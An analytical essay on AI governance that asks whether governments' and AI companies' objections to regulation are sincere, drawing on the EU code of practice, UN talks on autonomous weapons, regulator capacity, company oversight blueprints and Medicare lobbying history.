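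By the start of August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Mistral signed in the same month that its chief executive joined the call to postpone parts of the Act. Both companies' positions were consistent, because the duties applied with or without a signature, and a signatory could expect a simpler relationship with the regulator. An insincere company would also want that simpler relationship, so signing is weak evidence of sincerity.

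Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The second complaint has some basis. For example, the code generally expects developers to use independent outside evaluators, whereas the Act requires evaluations but does not require outsiders to do them. But neither complaint is about definitions going out of date. Making the code easier to revise would not reduce legal uncertainty and might increase it.

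xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions an over-reach and said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. It therefore has to demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in some other way. Its choice shows that a company could accept the safety terms without the rest, so an objection to the copyright chapter can't by itself explain why Meta stayed out altogether. Meta may have had a separate objection to the safety chapter. It has published the weights of many of its models, and a developer can't monitor copies that run on other people's computers as easily as a model on its own servers.

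Fourteen months later Meta signed the Joint Commitment, which it reportedly did much to shape. Under the commitment, external auditors answer to the company, not to a regulator. Together, the two decisions suggest that Meta objects less to outside scrutiny than to scrutiny with legal consequences. This is equally consistent with a principled preference for flexible rules and with an attempt to avoid regulation, but not with the claim that outdated wording is the main problem.

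Under the Act, the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, by up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies therefore risked no fine under these provisions for the first year, whether or not they signed the code. Now that the Commission can enforce the duties, a company that stays in the code and accepts stricter revisions would reveal more about its motives than it did by signing in 2025.

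### Autonomous weapons and the missing definition

States have argued about definitions for longer than AI companies have. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its parties have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments want a sixth protocol with binding prohibitions and restrictions. Others, including the United States, prefer nonbinding political declarations.

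In 2023 the American government gave the lack of a shared definition as a main reason not to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense's *'Not the right time'* (2023) reports that a State Department spokesman said states had "basic disagreements" about which weapons they were discussing. The difficulty was real, since a broad definition might cover an old-fashioned landmine, which explodes without a human decision, while a narrow one might cover nothing that exists. According to a summary by the US Congressional Research Service, China had proposed to define the weapons as indiscriminate lethal systems that have no human oversight and that nobody can shut off. A state could support a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it would want to build, so offering a definition is not enough to show good faith.

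The United States also worried that a treaty on weapons would miss other dangerous uses of AI, such as software that mistakes a hospital for a military base and passes the error on to a human commander. In February 2023 it launched an alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, whose ten measures came largely from existing Pentagon policy. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, told Breaking Defense that the declaration's principles were commendable but that any state could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity".

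By 2024 the American government was offering its own definition of autonomous weapons, which it expected to last. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets on its own. The United States' *Resolution 78/241 “Lethal autonomous weapons systems”*, a submission to the UN Secretary-General, explains that this definition describes what the weapon does, regardless of how sophisticated it is. According to the submission, definitions based on technical criteria or "levels" of autonomy might become obsolete, like a law of war that depended on whether a rocket burned solid or liquid fuel. The same reasoning favours defining an AI model by its abilities rather than by the number of operations in its training.

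The CCW's expert group moved in that direction. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A further clause allows later changes to the description or the exclusion of certain types of system. Many of the draft's prohibitions are broad standards that don't depend on any particular technology. For instance, it would forbid any autonomous weapon whose effects its users can't anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires.

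On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus, including a description of the weapons, so the lack of a definition was no longer a reason to wait. A week later, the American delegate praised the description as flexible and clear and said that agreement on it had "long eluded us", according to an automatic transcript of the meeting in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

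### What governments wanted next

At the same meeting, governments set out what they hoped the CCW's review conference would decide in November:

| Government | What it wanted | Its stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiations on a protocol | The technology leaves no more time, and differing national interpretations could undermine the law |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, perhaps with some politically binding parts | More discussion alone would not match the urgency or the progress so far |
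| France | Negotiations if possible, otherwise any mandate that could win consensus | Experts still had to settle questions such as how to review modified weapons |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone | It supports the continuous development of rules for emerging technologies |
| India | More structured discussion, with enough time | Rules should keep pace with the technology without impeding legitimate research |
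| Russia | Further discussion in the same expert group | Existing law applies fully, and autonomous weapons can reduce humanitarian harm |
| United States | Several years of detailed expert work | States need to clarify how existing law applies and keep up with new technology and practice |

India's reasons come closest to the worry that legal definitions will go out of date. Russia's position hardly depends on this worry, because Russia sees no convincing case for any new restrictions.

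The United States set out its case more fully in a working paper of 4 November. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the United States proposed five more years of work towards a nonbinding instrument, which states could adopt and update faster than a treaty. It also argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. The last point is an argument about harm, so the American position could be a principled preference for flexible rules.

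The argument about speed is weaker. A nonbinding text avoids ratification, which can take years. But the CCW decides by consensus, so one objector could hold up an update to a nonbinding instrument as easily as an update to a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to finish a draft protocol in one year, much less than the five years spent on the nonbinding option, which was supposed to be faster. The argument about separate regimes has a similar problem, because a voluntary instrument also has little effect on countries that ignore it.

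American conduct on the nonbinding text is more informative. A government that opposes a treaty only because treaties are hard to change has less reason to weaken a document that binds nobody. Yet *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that two diplomatic sources told Reuters the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to the expert group's draft. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the two countries forced out several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. At the September meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. A state may resist nonbinding wording because it could later become the basis of a treaty,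 but that too is an objection to the substance.

Some of the American objections to the substance are old and reasoned. In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, published by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. It had explained in its 2024 submission that an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a machine recommends a strike has control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement, while an air force system that takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground removes control and saves lives. The government had made this case since at least 2018, so it did not invent the argument to block the 2026 text.

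Varella recounts that the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to relax its terms of use, which forbid fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, and that the government designated the company a "supply chain risk" when it refused. This casts doubt on the government's belief in voluntary restraint, since a government with that belief might have welcomed a supplier's voluntary limit. The government could answer that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how an army fights. That is a serious argument about who has authority, but it is unrelated to how quickly legal definitions go out of date.

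### The November 2026 review conference

In late October, before the conference opened on 16 November, 163 countries voted in a UN committee to urge the CCW to start negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, as Magnus Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

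The mandate grew weaker as the conference went on. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold describes the main versions:

1. The starting proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a clear majority backed it.
2. During the last night, treaty supporters offered an instrument "containing binding and non-binding elements".
3. At about two in the morning, the text called for states to "negotiate" an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions, without settling whether it would be binding.
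4. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028. It will decide only at the end whether to recommend a binding protocol or a nonbinding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, suggested to reporters that the result could be seen as either positive or negative, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

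The offer of mixed elements was a good test because it should have appealed to anyone worried mainly about obsolescence. States could have put lasting principles in the binding part and changeable detail in the non-binding part. Russia later resisted even a text that left the legal form open, which is consistent with its public view that no new restrictions are needed. Its opposition was not safety-washing, because it misled nobody about what it wanted. The American position is harder to judge because the talks took place behind closed doors. Løvold holds both countries responsible for the outcome but attributes the final objections to Russia. The United States may have been willing to accept more than Russia was, or may have had no need to object while Russia did.

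Treaty supporters deserve the same scrutiny. A state with no autonomous weapons and no plans to build any gives up little by calling for a ban, so its support is weaker evidence of its motives than support from a country with a large arms industry. Some supporters also knew that the consensus rule made a protocol unlikely, so they risked even less by asking for one.

They can show that they mean it. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, points to Article 8 of the convention, under which a state can propose a new protocol in writing and a majority of the parties (at least 65) can convene a negotiating conference. In November, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Panama has expressed interest in Article 8, but others may hesitate to negotiate over the objections of the largest military powers. South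 Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the talks outside the convention, because splitting them between several forums could deepen divisions among states.

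## The objection that regulators lack the capacity to enforce

Applying even a good legal definition takes staff, money and legal powers, and opponents of AI laws often say that governments have too little of all three. A law that nobody enforces burdens only the companies careful enough to obey it. Because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, the industry may also end up writing its own rules.

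Suppose, using invented numbers, that complying with a testing law costs a developer $20 million a year and the fine for ignoring it is $100 million. If the regulator catches 5% of offenders, ignoring the law costs $5 million on average, so a developer that does so saves $15 million compared with a rival that complies. Ignoring the law becomes more expensive than complying once the regulator catches more than 20% of offenders or the fine exceeds $400 million. Larger fines can therefore partly make up for a shortage of inspectors, although a start-up may be unable to pay them.

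Pledges are enforced even more weakly than laws, because a careless company risks no fine. Weak enforcement is a reason to prefer a pledge to a law only if the law would also do some harm, such as giving the public false confidence or protecting large companies from competitors that can't afford the paperwork.

Some research supports the worry about who writes the rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and nine named information management. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too heavily over others. The risk of capture is a good reason to design a regulator carefully,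 but it doesn't justify having none, since a lack of regulation is one of the outcomes a captured government would produce.

### What three regulators have to work with

The main American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most proposals use the older name. According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion last year, including $10 million for CAISI.

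IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million, including a loan from another federal fund. It estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. In IFP's model, a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people and leave nothing for computing. Federal salaries are capped at around $250,000, which the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls a fraction of what industry offers.

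CAISI has no statute of its own either. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to give it one and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports.

Some of CAISI's problems have little to do with money, and a shortage of AI experts doesn't explain them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired and fired a director within days in April, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

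The same report puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which would make the British budget around $80 million. In 2025 the institute's website listed more than 100 technical staff. But the British government set it up as a research body, not a regulator, and it tests models by agreement with their developers.

The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers. The Commission said in 2024 that the office would employ more than 140 people, including technologists, lawyers and economists. Since 2 August 2026, after a year's grace period, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to general-purpose models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It has had only four months to show how well it can use these powers.

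"Weak capacity" therefore means different things in different countries. British regulators mainly lack legal powers, while American regulators lack both powers and money. A company that raises the objection should be able to say which shortage it means, because a larger budget won't help a regulator that has no right to see a model.

### Remedies, and how an industry could capture them

Governments could charge AI companies for the cost of supervising them. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes regulating developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A 1% levy on that spending would raise $90 million from nine companies spending $1 billion each, more than IFP's full estimate for CAISI.

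American drug companies have paid fees of this kind since 1992, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted deadlines for its reviews in return. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that drugs approved just before a deadline had safety problems more often than others, although FDA staff disputed their data. A regulator that has to renegotiate its income with the companies it inspects may start to put their wish for speed first. Legislators can reduce this risk by fixing the levy in the statute.

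Experts on loan from industry could fill vacancies faster than ordinary recruitment. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would let researchers and engineers serve temporary "tours of duty" in government. But an engineer who expects to return to a company next year has a reason not to offend it, and one who leaves a regulator for industry takes confidential knowledge with them.

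The accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors, and obtained leaked lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly for using those lists. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) names this board among the precedents for the AI regulator it proposes. One- or two-year bans on moving between a regulator and the companies it oversees would help, though they would also make it harder for the regulator to recruit.

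Private auditors could supply more people than an agency could soon hire. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that claims about AI safety now rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select, and it proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Anthropic worries that developers will go "evaluator shopping" for whoever asks the least of them. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a common industry fund could pay the evaluators.

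*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that supports these suggestions. Some industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, as usual. Others received a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central pool, and a second team rechecked some of the readings. Auditors under the usual system routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. An AI evaluation would be harder to recheck, because two competent teams may honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is, but they could at least compare the tests they ran.

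Legislators can also phase duties in while a regulator hires. OpenAI would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". Unless the law defines "sufficient", a company could delay the duty indefinitely by lobbying against CAISI's budget. A fixed deadline removes that incentive. Anthropic, for example, would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment.

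OpenAI would also let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware. Suppose 20 models a year need evaluation and CAISI can finish 8 in time. Developers could release the other 12 unevaluated, and every cut to CAISI's budget would increase that number. Developers do need protection from endless delay, but the law could provide it by allowing CAISI a single extension of fixed length.

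Governments could also share evaluations, so that each country doesn't have to repeat the same tests. Google hopes that other governments will automatically accept models that its proposed American body has verified. This would spare small countries a lot of work, but if the industry captured that body, its lenient verdicts would apply in all of those countries at once.

### Five companies' plans for their own oversight

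Large developers disagree about what a regulator should be able to do. The table draws on three companies' own proposals and, for Microsoft and Meta, on *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026).

| Company | Who would examine models | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The developer and an independent evaluator, with a government agency reviewing their reports | The agency, directly or through a court |
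| OpenAI | CAISI, and assessors that CAISI certifies | Only the developer |
| Google | Auditors that the developer hires, reporting to an industry-funded body | Unclear; at first, developers would vouch for their own compliance |
| Microsoft (2023) | Outside testers, as part of a licence application | A new regulator, by refusing the licence |
| Meta | The government, during training, with help from company staff | Only the developer |

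Anthropic and OpenAI do the most to build up public capacity, while only Anthropic and Microsoft clearly let a public body stop a release.

Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release more models until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Anthropic offers these powers as options and says legislators could begin with something lighter. One optional safeguard would let the agency act only on listed grounds, not on its own assessment of risk. The grounds include a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. This would suit an agency with few experts, since it would mostly check whether others had done their work. But the agency could not act if a qualified evaluator with full access was too lenient.

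OpenAI's blueprint covers resources thoroughly, asking for a permanent statute, adequate funding, faster hiring at competitive pay and access to classified computers. Contrary to what Pielemeier and colleagues write, OpenAI also addresses whether CAISI should be able to halt releases. Its *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* says that the goal is not a regulator that "approves or blocks deployments". CAISI would evaluate models and recommend precautions, and developers would publish its findings and their own response. A company that ignored a bad result would risk embarrassment, and perhaps liability if the model later caused severe harm, but it could still sell the model.

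The blueprint also asks for federal preemption of state laws on the same risks once the federal framework is in place. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup* objects that OpenAI specifies preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the blueprint depends. If Congress passed preemption first, the states would lose their powers over these risks before CAISI had gained any. OpenAI's proposed order would avoid this, but Congress might not follow it.

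Google's proposal addresses the problem of pay most directly. Its frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO) would use industry money to pay market salaries, and its staff could hold security clearances. A federal agency would supervise the FARO, whose board would include independent directors and industry representatives. Google cites precedents including the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces binding rules for American brokers, so a FARO could become a serious regulator.

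At first, though, it would enforce little. Auditors would check only whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, using a predefined set of documents. The developer could respond to problems before the auditors finalised their report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. In Google's own summary of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) calls these audits "voluntary".

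The Morning, a Sri Lankan newspaper, asks how a FARO would avoid the capture that critics see in financial self-regulators. Google relies on the independent directors and the federal supervisor to prevent it, but does not say how many directors should be independent or who should appoint them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicts that design choices will determine whether a FINRA-style AI regulator works at all.

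Microsoft's 2023 plan, which may no longer reflect its view, would have a regulator license both models and large data centres. Of the five proposals, it would need the most capacity. A shortage of staff delays releases under a licensing system, but under OpenAI's deadline it lets them go ahead unexamined. Developers therefore have a reason to want a well-staffed regulator under Microsoft's plan and a slow one under OpenAI's.

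Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects review before release. He proposes instead that companies give the government partly trained models and provide technical staff to help. Officials would learn about new abilities earlier than under the other plans, but they would depend on Meta's engineers to interpret what they saw and would have no power to act on it. Zuckerberg says the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month". His objection is to delay, so a larger budget for CAISI should not change his mind.

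### Paying for a regulator and submitting to it

A company that opposes a law only because the regulator is too weak should want a stronger regulator. Saying so is easy when taxpayers would pay for it, so support for CAISI's budget is only modest evidence of sincerity, though it is stronger evidence if CAISI would publish its findings. Accepting a levy is better evidence because the company pays, but $10 million a year is little for a large developer to pay if the regulator stays harmless. An insincere company would have much more to lose than a sincere one by giving inspectors access to unreleased models and supporting a law that lets them act on what they find.

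A company that sincerely thinks a new agency isn't ready to block releases can say what would make the agency ready. For example, it might agree to let CAISI block releases once the agency had $84 million a year and had completed nine in ten evaluations on time for two years. OpenAI's call for phased duties would be stronger evidence of sincerity if it included such a condition.

A company would show bad faith most clearly if it told one committee that CAISI is too weak to test models and then asked another to hold down CAISI's funding. Trade associations may do this on a company's behalf, so an outsider should read their letters too.

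A developer's opposition to giving a regulator more power is harder to interpret when the regulator may not be independent. If CAISI's staff answer informally to the White House, a developer might reasonably fear that officials would block its model for political reasons. It could still support giving the agency that power with safeguards. Anthropic suggests that the agency should have to go to court, and that no developer should suffer for reasons unrelated to its models. A developer that rejects every such safeguard as inadequate probably objects to the power itself.

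The objection is more awkward for governments to make, because they set the regulator's budget. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reports. The administration later asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, slightly more than IFP's minimum. That request counts in the administration's favour, but leaving CAISI without a permanent director counts against it, since an appointment would need no new money.

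### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

For most countries, even $27 million a year would be a lot to spend on testing models built abroad. In 2024 the United Nations' advisory body on AI reported that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, belonged to none of the seven international AI governance initiatives it examined. Many governments therefore have little say in the rules, as well as few people to apply them.

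The leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal on 21 September 2026 that addresses this shortage. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had joined by the launch, and others could still do so. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
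2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation".
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The second request matters most to signatories such as Kenya and Moldova, which would struggle to pay for an institute as large as Britain's. If 20 countries split the $84 million that IFP thinks CAISI needs, each would pay $4.2 million a year. A shared evaluator could also offer experts more interesting work than 20 small offices could.

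The evaluator might still have no models to test. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and neither country had signed by 23 September. Nor had Britain, India, Japan or South Korea, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. A developer could refuse a request from an evaluator without legal powers behind it. The signatories could make access to models a condition of selling in their markets. The EU already has a power of this kind, and developers would find it harder to ignore a group that also includes Australia, Canada and Singapore.

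The Call does not commit anyone to this. It gives no budget or deadline and does not specify which law would make testing mandatory. In *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the appeals for capacity-building but said that the urgency required practical solutions.

Signing required little of these governments, as signing the Joint Commitment required little of companies. Contributing money and staff to a shared evaluator would be better evidence of their motives, particularly if they let it examine developers in their own countries. Canada, for instance, could invite it to test the models of Cohere, a Canadian company, and agree in advance to publish the results.

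## Comparing an actor's positions across bills, audiences and years

A company's position on one bill rarely shows why the company holds it. But companies take positions on many bills, and they explain those positions to legislators, investors and voters over several years. Scholars of the American welfare state also use such records, to work out why business groups sometimes supported a welfare programme shortly before it became law, after fighting it for years.

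Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, asked whether business support for social policy was real. A group's stated position may reflect what it thinks it can get, which they call an "induced" or "strategic" preference. Suppose a developer would prefer no AI law, would tolerate a transparency law, and would strongly oppose a law that lets an agency block releases. In a year when no bill is likely to pass, it opposes the transparency bill. When the legislature seems ready to let an agency block releases, it supports the transparency bill instead. Its preferences have not changed, but someone who looked only at the second year would think it wanted regulation.

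### What business groups said about Medicare

In *The “Problem of Preferences”*, Broockman (2012) applied this idea to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans that Congress created in 1965. He traced what two business groups, the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) and the US Chamber of Commerce, said as the law became more likely to pass.

Until the autumn of 1964, the NAM and the Chamber both denied that older people needed any such programme. The NAM called it "not needed and therefore undesirable" in its pamphlets, and a Chamber representative, Karl Schlotterbeck, told Congress in January 1964 that "we do not need social security medicine". In September the NAM told its field staff to organise "MAXIMUM COMMUNICATION" to Congress from businesses opposing it.

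President Lyndon Johnson's Democrats then won the November election by a landslide. Later that month the NAM met business leaders and counted only two dependable opponents of Medicare on the House committee that would handle the bill. It urged its members to back a voluntary insurance plan from the committee's senior Republican, John Byrnes, so that they could "at least" argue for separate financing if Medicare was inevitable. In February 1965 a NAM benefits supervisor wrote to Byrnes that industry could strongly support five features of his plan. Each was an advantage over Johnson's bill but not over having no programme. By May, Schlotterbeck was telling Congress that some retired people did have trouble paying for care.

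Older people's finances had hardly changed in those months, but the politics had, so politics better explains the new position. The groups' message also varied with the audience. While the NAM was helping Byrnes, it told its own members not to take "an attitude of surrender towards Medicare" and asked them to keep lobbying the House. Broockman reads the NAM's January 1965 poll of its members as showing almost unanimous opposition to Medicare in any form.

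The tactic backfired when the committee's chairman, Wilbur Mills, combined Johnson's hospital insurance with Byrnes's plan and a proposal from the American Medical Association, and Congress passed all three. Byrnes struggled to argue against a bill that contained his own ideas. Legislators can therefore use a company's support for a law even if the company never meant it.

Broockman gives four reasons why an actor might misstate its preferences:

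1. It supports a feasible outcome because it expects something worse otherwise.
2. It offers support in return for a place in the negotiations.
3. It accepts a law now because the law will shape later politics in its favour.
4. It pretends to oppose a law that it likes better than nothing, in order to win concessions.

Because of the fourth reason, even opposition to a bill does not prove that a company would rather have no law.

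### Swenson's objection

Broockman was mainly disputing Peter Swenson, who had read the letter to Byrnes as a sign of real business support. Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, replied that Broockman had treated the official positions of national associations as the opinions of businesses. He argues that businesses were deeply divided and that many large corporations sincerely supported public health insurance, partly for economic reasons. One of his sources is a union memo from July 1964 on how much the three big carmakers might save under Medicare. He also says that the benefits supervisor did not speak for the NAM, and that no worse alternative was under consideration for business groups to fear.

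Broockman (2019), in *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, answered Swenson with further comparisons over time. For example, Swenson had pointed out that a 1965 joint statement by state manufacturers' associations did not object to Medicare's core, but one signatory, the Illinois Manufacturers' Association, had told Congress a year earlier that Medicare was "socialistic legislation". Swenson had also cited Byrnes's recollection that General Motors did not mind Medicare much. Broockman suggests that the company may have played down its concern about Medicare so that Byrnes would concentrate on fighting bills it feared more.

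Broockman has the better case about the two associations, whose arguments changed too quickly for a change of mind to be likely. Swenson's warning still matters, because an association may speak for its most active members and ignore the rest. An AI company's own letters are therefore better evidence of its position than its trade group's.

AI also differs from Medicare in that the facts have changed along with the politics. In 2024 Anthropic opposed prescriptive rules, and in 2026 it asked for compulsory testing. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chief executive said the risks had not been clear enough for precise regulation until models such as Claude Mythos Preview showed they were real. This may be true, but public concern about AI grew in the same period, so the change alone does not show whether Anthropic was responding to evidence or to politics. Comparing positions taken a few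 weeks apart, or presented to two audiences at the same time, avoids much of this problem.

### Five companies and four disputes

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The legislature passed it in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, is much less strict. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

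New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It originally would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

The fourth dispute is over federal preemption of state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 to 1. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it had clearly lost, so a recorded vote can be as strategic as a letter. In December Trump signed an executive order to discourage states from regulating AI. Senator Brian Schatz's office announced a bill by six senators to repeal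 the order.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed: safety rules for frontier models should be federal, and the bill would drive talent away | Resisted: California should accept federal or European arrangements instead | Welcomed it after the signing, but still preferred a federal law | Supports: one national standard |
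| Google | "Oppose unless amended": unworkable, and unfair to responsible developers | No prominent position of its own | Trade groups that represent it opposed the bill | Supports, with a light federal framework |
| Meta | Raised "concerns": the bill would deter open-source releases and relied on standards that did not exist | After it passed: a step in the right direction, with room for improvement | Trade groups that represent it opposed the bill | Supports: different state rules hold back development |
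| Microsoft | No prominent position of its own | No prominent position of its own | A trade group that represents it opposed the bill | Lobbyists acting for it backed the 2025 moratorium |
| Anthropic | "Support if amended", then neutral: benefits probably exceeded costs | Supported before the final vote: makes transparency compulsory | Criticised an early version as too broad, later backed the law | Opposed the 2025 moratorium: too blunt without a federal standard |

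### Did opposition fall once legislators met the objection?

SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 in almost every way, not just in the provisions that drew objections. So a company that disliked SB 1047's audits, one that disliked its liability provisions and one that disliked all regulation would each have found SB 53 easier to accept. Amendments to a single bill are more informative because they change fewer things at once.

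Anthropic's position on SB 1047 changed with such amendments. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency and focus on penalties for actual catastrophes rather than let the state enforce detailed precautions beforehand. In August legislators dropped the agency and limited the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Its opposition weakened when legislators met its objections, as one would expect of a sincere critic. A skeptic might reply that Anthropic withheld support to win concessions, which is Broockman's fourth reason, and that it still did not endorse the weaker bill.

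Anthropic's support for SB 53 is better evidence, because the company announced it several days before the legislature's final vote, when the bill could still have failed. Its record on the RAISE Act resembles its record on SB 1047. Co-founder Jack Clark complained in June 2025 that the RAISE Act was too broad and that large fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies. Anthropic backed the law after Hochul narrowed it and cut the fines.

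In an August 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules for frontier models, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions. Wiener was right, but a company can object to who makes a rule without objecting to its content. SB 53 was also a state law, so OpenAI's resistance to it was consistent with the letter.

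OpenAI's proposed alternative is more revealing. In August 2025 it urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to let the federal AI centre, CAISI, test their models. This would have avoided duplicate paperwork, but because agreements with CAISI are voluntary, a nonbinding commitment could have replaced a legal duty. A company worried only about duplication could have asked California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, once Congress had passed one.

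OpenAI also warned that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Hacker and Pierson argue that such threats give business more power over states than over the federal government, since moving to another state is easier than moving abroad. By this reasoning, a company that only wanted to escape regulation should be happy to leave it to the states. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's preference for a federal law is sincere, because California can regulate models offered there by companies based elsewhere, and Congress has passed very little.

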